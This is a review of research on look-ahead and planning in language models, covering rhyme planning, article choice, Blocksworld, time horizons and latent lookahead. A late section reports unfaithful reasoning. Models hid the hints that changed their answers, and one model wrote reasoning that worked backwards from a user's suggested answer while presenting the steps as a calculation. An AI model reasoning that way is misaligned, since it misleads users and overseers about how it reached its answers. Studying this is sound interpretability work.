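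∇_i (total error) = ∇_i ℓ_i + ∇_i ℓ_(i+1) + … + ∇_i ℓ_n

The term ∇_i ℓ_j describes how small changes to the weights used at position i would change the error at position j. All the terms except ∇_i ℓ_i train the model to do processing at position i that helps with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the next one.

In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that probes could partly predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's activity at a single position, but it was still unclear why that information was there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

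To separate them, the researchers trained "myopic" models using only the ∇_i ℓ_i term. A myopic model can still read its earlier activity, but its training doesn't reward it for preparing that activity in advance. If an ordinary model does much better, pre-caching must be useful.

On an artificial task, the ordinary model calculated values before it needed them. It read a list of random numbers. Its target at each position was usually the current number x, but occasionally the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. When 30 per cent of positions required the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. The ordinary model calculated sines in advance even when only 1 per cent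 of positions required the sum, so any given sine had a 90 per cent chance of never being used.

Ordinary text gave a different result. A small model with GPT-2's design had an average error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The error scale is logarithmic, so the normal model gave the correct token about 13 per cent more probability (e^0.12 ≈ 1.13). A model with no access to earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without pre-caching. The difference between normal and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

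*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It examined linear maps that predicted up to five tokens ahead from the activity of Google's Gemma 2. The maps relied more on information that helped with the next token than on pre-cached information.

These results explain where information about later tokens comes from, but not whether it influences the words in between. Pre-cached information may go unused until the model reaches the later token. A breadcrumb, which helps predict the next token as well as later ones, can also be part of a plan. For example, a model choosing between "a" and "an" will predict better if it already represents the noun, so training on next-token prediction alone favors representing the noun early.

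### A carrot and a rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a longer example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they built an approximate copy of the model that replaces part of its processing with 30 million *features*. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features had led to "rabbit", then tested the trace by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

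The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound became active at the word "it" and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These features later promoted the final word. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". This is the best evidence that the model was choosing earlier words to fit its ending, because suppression tests activity that the model produced by itself.

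In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, usually in a sentence that suited it. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The injected word had overridden the need to rhyme, so the 70 per cent figure measures how strongly such a feature can control a line when injected. It may have less control in normal writing.

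Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. The couplet is still good evidence that the model looked ahead. The model represented two possible endings at once, but the experiments don't show that it searched by working out a line for each and comparing them.

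### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen turned the findings about the couplet into a definition. Under their definition, a model engages in latent planning only if its representation of a later word or concept meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it.

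The second condition excludes many cases in which a model represents a word before writing it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation has not shaped the words leading up to "Austin".

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" will follow. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's open-weight model family. All five got "a"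 right more than 80 per cent of the time, but they differed on "an".

| Parameters | Performance on "an" | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | always wrote "a" | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes right, improving with size | far more active when the model was right than when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | over 80 per cent right | many active, whether the model was right or wrong |

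In a similar task, a prompt described some animals leaving and the model had to continue "Now there". Small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so their failures weren't simply due to an inability to compute the answer.

To test whether the noun features affected the article, the researchers set them to zero where a model had succeeded. The probability of "an" fell, while the probability of "a" barely changed. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The noun features therefore matter mainly when the model has to use the less common article, "an".

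Boosting the noun features for "accountant" makes the model more likely to write "an", and most of this effect must depend on intermediate features, such as those for "say *an*", because it disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed. This counts against the simpler explanation that the pattern for "accountant" happens to resemble the pattern that produces "an", so that boosting one directly boosts the other. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. The researchers consider this much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

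This case meets both conditions, but the models plan only one word beyond the next. The ability also seems to vary from case to case. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but most of the computation for the rhyme seems to have happened late in the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers boosted these features early, every model except the smallest produced the rhyme more than two words early.

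When the researchers replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines the models had written with and without the new sound, removed the last word of each, and steered the models towards the new rhyme. If a model had chosen its earlier words to lead to the new rhyme, the line written with the new sound should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. The models did equally well with either line.

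A few features in the larger models affected the short phrase leading up to a word. For example, boosting a feature for "night" in a children's story could make a model write "in the night". But even in the largest model, at most 10 per cent of such attempts produced coherent text that contained the chosen word and had adapted to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many first lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer:

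steering pattern = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

Adding this pattern at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. The researchers then tested whether the earlier words in the second line led toward the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, leaving a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and asked the model to fill in the last word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the fragment indicated that it came from a poem. When the line had been written with the pattern added, the models chose a word with the new rhyme about as reliably.

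Maar and colleagues' result and the weak planning in Qwen-3 may be compatible. A line can pass the deletion test even if only its last few words, such as "in the", make the rhyme more likely. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four examples to two attention heads, which usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's test was also more demanding. The models could still see the first line, and the researchers steered them towards the new rhyme in both conditions, so any small advantage of the altered line would have been hard to detect.

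Steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous. The activity there has to represent how that word sounds, so changing it may have the same effect as rewriting the line. The rhyme would then change even in a model that doesn't select it until the last word of the second line. A line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme that depends on activity there is better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in the Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

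### A rhyme that the model stores but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can read at the line break with what the models use. They tested Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, the probes did much better.

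The line break was also more informative in larger models. In Gemma-3, a probe at the line break outperformed one at the first word of the second line by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest models showed a clear difference.

The researchers used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", copying the model's activity from one line to the other. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. These models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could also detect the rhyme at the line break.

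Gemma-3-27B used both positions, but in different layers. Copying activity at the rhyming word redirected completions in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, just as copying activity at the line break began to have that effect. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only the information these heads carried from the rhyming word to the line break redirected 57 per cent of completions, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activity there. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

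The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Still, the difference from the other models is large, and a steering experiment with more data gave the same pattern. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, and it isn't clear what does. The experiment also measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it tests forward planning but not whether the model adapts the rest of the line. The activity at the line break may represent a sound copied from the first line, whereas Claude's features represented particular words that had not yet appeared.

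### The same prompt and some computer code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymed, but the researchers found no features that both represented "habit" in advance and affected the words before it. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined only at the last word. A good rhyme alone therefore doesn't show that a model planned it, since two models can complete the same couplet by different methods.

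The researchers applied the same criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the program had to refer to that item as 1. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduced the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list incorrectly.

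The researchers classified 13 of the tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In some of these, the planned token already appeared in the prompt, so its features might only have reflected the prompt. In others, suppressing the features produced nonsense, possibly because the intervention had damaged the model. The 13 tasks are therefore useful examples, but they don't show how often models plan when writing code.

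The researchers had used a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The base version, without that training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, the base model had features for both a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that belonged in a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. Instruction training may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form.

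### Does a model plan its whole response?

Zhichen Dong and colleagues made the broader claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) that models plan features of an entire response before they begin to write it. As evidence, they showed that probes could predict those features from a model's activity at the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen consider this insufficient because predicting a feature from a model's activity does not show that the model planned it, just as predicting later even numbers would not show that it had planned them.

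Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the experiments, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for another sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong's group had used, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the animal from the other prompt appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

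The earlier words in the sentences also did little to narrow down the animal. One model wrote about a "small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. This makes backward planning unlikely. The patching result is less conclusive about forward planning, because the model could still use the rest of the prompt, which might have contained the same information. But it does show that the activity the probe measured was not enough to determine the animal.

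### How far ahead, and along how many paths?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activity before it answers is related to its later decisions. They used *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a,b) is the probability that A has the value a and B has the value b, and the sum covers all combinations. Suppose A is a pattern of early activity that can take two equally common forms, and B is a later choice between left and right. If the form always matches the choice, the mutual information is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If it matches three-quarters of the time, the mutual information is 0.19 bits, and if the two are unrelated, it is 0. Real activity has too many possible patterns to count, so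 the researchers first trained another network to compress it into a limited set of codes.

Experiments with small models trained on several tasks suggest that how far ahead a model prepares depends on what its task requires. In one task, the model learned an artificial grammar in which each token depended mostly on its neighbours. The information that early activity carried about the model's decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. In another task, the model read the connections of a network in random order and had to write a path from a start to a goal. Here the information did not fall steadily. For paths with two intermediate points, early activity carried more information about the second point than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal.

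Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy path that did not solve the task, and the three shared no intermediate points. For the problems a model solved, the researchers measured how much information its early activity carried about the correct path it didn't use, then divided that by the information the activity carried about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activity carried more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

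| Training | Path length, including start and goal | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens at once | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

With next-token training, early activity carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused solution as about the decoy in the short problems, but only 1.45 times as much in the long ones. Training a model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio for the long problems but not for the short ones.

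These ratios suggest that the models retained information about a route they didn't take. Sion found no clear sign of this in the stricter test on Gemma-4-31B-it, but that test looked for traces of a worse option that the model had rejected. Here the unused path was just as good as the chosen one, and the models had been trained only on path-finding.

The measure also can't show that a model compared the two paths. A model might mark every point that connects to the goal, and its activity would then be related to both paths without any comparison. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of planning. They didn't alter the activity related to the unused path, so it isn't known whether that activity influenced which path the model chose.

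## Can language models work out the steps to a goal?

A model needs to look only a few words ahead to finish a couplet or choose "an". Many goals take far more steps, and an early step can make later ones harder or impossible. Researchers often test language models on such goals with *Blocksworld*, an old planning puzzle in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

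### Four blocks

Suppose block A is on D, D is on B, and B is on the table, with C beside it. The goal is to have B on A and D on C. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, use this problem, with different labels, as the worked example in their prompts. The solution has six actions:

1. Lift A off D.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Lift D off B.
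4. Put D on C.
5. Pick up B.
6. Put B on A.

Looking ahead helps most with the second action. The hand could put A on C, but D has to go on C two actions later, so A would have to move again and the solution would take at least eight actions.

A model might write out all six actions before anything moves, producing a plan in text that a program can check by carrying out each action in turn. The planning would be latent if the model wrote only "put A on the table" while its activations already represented D's move to C and used it to rule out putting A there. But a model could also reach the goal without comparing any options, by following a simple rule of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This rule takes eight actions here and solves every Blocksworld problem. Reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead, even when it takes hundreds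 of actions.

### From PlanBench to reasoning models

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet the models of the time often failed them. When the researchers renamed the objects and actions, the models failed almost completely. Valmeekam's group concluded that the models were retrieving text that resembled a plan rather than working out how each action would change the blocks. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can suggest plans for another program to check.

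The results changed with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long passages of working before they answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a program checked its plan. The disguised version replaced all names with random strings. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

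| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now. The scores already show that language models can produce correct plans by themselves, despite claims that they can't. Some of the plans had more than 200 steps. However, the models used far more computing power than the conventional programs, which ran on a single processor core.

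Memory of familiar puzzles doesn't explain Gemini's success with random names. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure. Switching from normal to random names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 among the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 among the kinds it never recognised.

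The models did best on problems where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and the best conventional program solved 38. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can ruin a level, Gemini solved 15 and the conventional program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table before building, as in the simple rule. These results suggest that the models are better at applying a reliable procedure many times than at comparing alternatives.

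Bohnet and colleagues found something similar when they measured the length of plans as well as their correctness. In one series of problems, Gemini 3 Pro had to take one particular block from each of many towers and stack these blocks together. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 wanted blocks, while the conventional programs failed at about 25 (one of them had a limit of only 60 seconds per problem). But these problems divide into separate parts, since clearing one tower never interferes with clearing another.

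When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58 per cent of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 per cent. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. A thorough search would have found the shorter plans, so the model was probably using a procedure that works but doesn't account for how the parts of the problem interact.

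### Tasks that take people a day or more

Agents built on language models also complete long tasks outside puzzles. The research organisation METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which depends on how long skilled people take over a task. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the model would have a 75 per cent chance on a 9-hour task and a 25 per cent chance on an 81-hour one.

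Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily plan 27 hours ahead or work for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. An agent can make a change, run the program, read the error and decide what to do next. Like a robot using model predictive control, it may need to look only a little way ahead if it can keep observing the results. Success therefore shows that the agent can keep making progress towards a distant goal,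 but not how many of the steps it represented at the start.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

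Models do less well when answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 35 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. Such tasks may give an agent less feedback for correcting mistakes, but they also require judgement and knowledge of the project, so the lower scores aren't necessarily due to poor planning.

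### How next-token training can miss the first step

The training itself may have been one cause of the early failures. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described how in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), using a problem called *path-star*. Several arms lead out from a central point. The model gets the connections in random order and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm.

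Suppose the centre is point 4 and the goal is point 3. The arms are 4–9–2–7, 4–1–8–3 and 4–6–5–10, and the prompt lists their nine connections in a jumble:

8–3, 4–6, 9–2, 4–1, 5–10, 4–9, 1–8, 2–7, 6–5

The right answer is 4, 1, 8, 3. Only the step from 4 to 1 is difficult, because three arms leave the centre. To choose the right one, the model has to trace the route back from the goal, from 3 to 8 and then from 8 to 1. Each later step takes just one look-up in the list.

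In ordinary training, the model receives the correct earlier points when it predicts each new one. It can therefore predict 8 by looking up what follows 1, and 3 by looking up what follows 8, without learning how to find 1. With this shortcut and a random guess at the first step, it gets

(1/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 78 per cent

of the training predictions right. But when it has to write the path by itself, it picks the right arm only a third of the time, and otherwise follows a wrong arm correctly to its end. More training doesn't necessarily help. Predicting 8 and 3 could have taught the model about the whole route, but once the shortcut predicts them perfectly, they produce no error to learn from.

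Bohnet and colleagues point out that Blocksworld contains the same problem. The table corresponds to the centre and each tower to an arm, and the prompt lists in random order which block is on which. A model has to work out which tower contains the target block before it can clear that tower.

### Training a model to look further

Writing the path backwards makes path-star easy, because each point has only one neighbour closer to the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned this reversed version. Hiding the earlier points of the answer during training also helped on some graphs, because the models could no longer use the shortcut.

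*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same position. At point 4, the model has to predict 1, 8 and 3 together, so it must find 8 without first seeing 1. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding experiments, this training helped with longer paths but not shorter ones, so it seems to help most when the answer depends on something several steps away.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, went further with *latent lookahead*, which gives the model extra computation before it commits to a token. At chosen positions, the model feeds its final activity back in as a new input, without turning it into a word. It does this τ times. Training adds a second term to the usual error:

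total error = next-token error − Σ_i Σ_j log p(x_(i+j) | latent step j)

Here i runs over the chosen positions, j runs from 1 to τ, and x_(i+j) is the correct token j places after position i. The first latent step therefore has to predict the next token, the second has to predict the one after it, and so on. The latent steps can all exchange information, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the next token.

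A small Sudoku illustrates the idea. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell can hold only 3, so the first must be 1. An ordinary model has to fill in the first cell before it reaches the later one. The table compares latent lookahead with ordinary training and with a version that adds the same number of blank "pause" tokens.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
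|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computing time alone doesn't explain the improvement on large Sudoku puzzles, since pause tokens had no effect there. Even with latent lookahead, the model failed almost two-thirds of them and improved little on mazes. The scores also don't show whether the model compares several continuations or just predicts one more accurately.

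### Plans in the activations

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of later steps in two ordinary language models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. They first trained both on Blocksworld problems that took up to six steps. On the hardest level, the models completed 61 and 63 per cent of the plans.

The researchers then took 400 problems that a model had solved and trained probes to predict its upcoming moves from its activity. The probes could predict a few moves ahead but were less accurate for more distant ones. The researchers also traced where the model got its information and found that it relied mainly on the goal description and the most recent steps.

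These models had some information about later moves before writing them. But each test problem had only one shortest solution, so the current state and the goal determined every later move, and a probe could have learned part of how to work out those moves itself. Men and colleagues also blocked information from earlier steps, which tests how the model uses those steps. They did not alter the information about future moves, so their results don't show that this information affected the current move.

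A model's early activity may also be a poor guide to what it will do later. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose that a model is uncertain at first because people wrote the prompt, and human text differs from its own. In their account, the model therefore starts with a plan based on what is generally common, and the plan settles as the model's own writing makes up more of the text it reads.

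In one experiment, two small models were asked to guess the heights of 60 random British adults, one after another. The experiment measured how well the models' activity at each comma predicted a number eight tokens later, almost three guesses ahead. The share of variation explained rose over the sequence to nearly 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and approached 1 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

In another experiment, researchers gave the models 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution to continue. When the true average was 10, the first number Llama added averaged −1.9. When the researchers instead gave it 64 numbers it had generated itself, the first number it added averaged 9.4. The same change made no clear difference when the true average was −10, and slightly increased the error when it was −30.

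The height experiment fits the idea that plans settle as a model writes, but repetition would be a simpler explanation. The model always chose its most probable token, which can lead to a repeating pattern. Its later numbers would then be easy to predict without any plan, as with the model that prints even numbers. Neither experiment had a goal that required several steps. The results are more useful as a warning that a probe might detect no plan at the end of a prompt but detect one later.

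### Searching on paper

Written reasoning avoids some of the limits of a single pass. Each sentence a model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can work out one consequence and then build on it. In path-star, it can write "3 connects to 8, 8 connects to 1, and 1 connects to the centre" before it answers, which turns the difficult first step into another look-up.

A language model can also write out a search as text. In the problem with four blocks, it might propose putting A on C, then check that step by writing that A would be covering C when D needed to go there. It could then go back to the point where it was holding A and put A on the table instead. Tree search in a game-playing program follows a similar cycle, but a programmer wrote that procedure, whereas a language model has to learn when a step may be wrong and how far back to go. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) proposes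 a way to train models in this kind of correction. Its tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 12 blocks and 39 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues found signs that Gemini 3 Pro uses its writing to compute. In successful attempts, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for every step of the shortest plan. One problem had 50 blocks and asked for block 3 on top of block 16, with seven blocks covering the first and three covering the second. Moving each covering block takes two actions, and so does the final move, so the shortest plan has

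2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions

At the usual rate, the model would write about 1,030 tokens of reasoning for this problem. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model traced both towers upwards, listed the blocks to remove, and then checked the resulting plan.

This is evidence of step-by-step calculation in text, though a longer plan would require more writing under almost any method. It is weaker evidence of search, because the summary describes one procedure carried out in order, with no rejected alternatives, and the problem didn't require considering any.

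Models can also do a good deal without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured time horizons under this restriction and found that they had doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same tasks and puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. It is still far below METR's 27 hours, but METR's agents also had tools and feedback and worked on different tasks, so written reasoning accounts for only part of the difference.

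### Do the written steps determine the answer?

A model may write a sensible argument for an answer it has reached in another way. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The steps the models did write down may also have contributed to their answers.

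Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a step in a model's written reasoning depended on an answer the user had suggested. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The researchers traced the model's features and found that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it.

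Both experiments used short questions with a suggested answer, which a model could answer without much working. Written steps are more likely to matter when a problem is too long for the model to solve without them. Even then, some of the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than from their content. In Noci and colleagues' experiments, blank tokens, which contain no reasoning, raised accuracy on the small Sudoku from 78 to 86 per cent.

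Editing the model's written reasoning is a more direct test, much like activation patching. If a model has listed the seven blocks covering block 3, a researcher could remove one from the list and see whether the plan leaves out the same block. Bohnet and colleagues could see only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so they could not run this test on the steps the model actually wrote.
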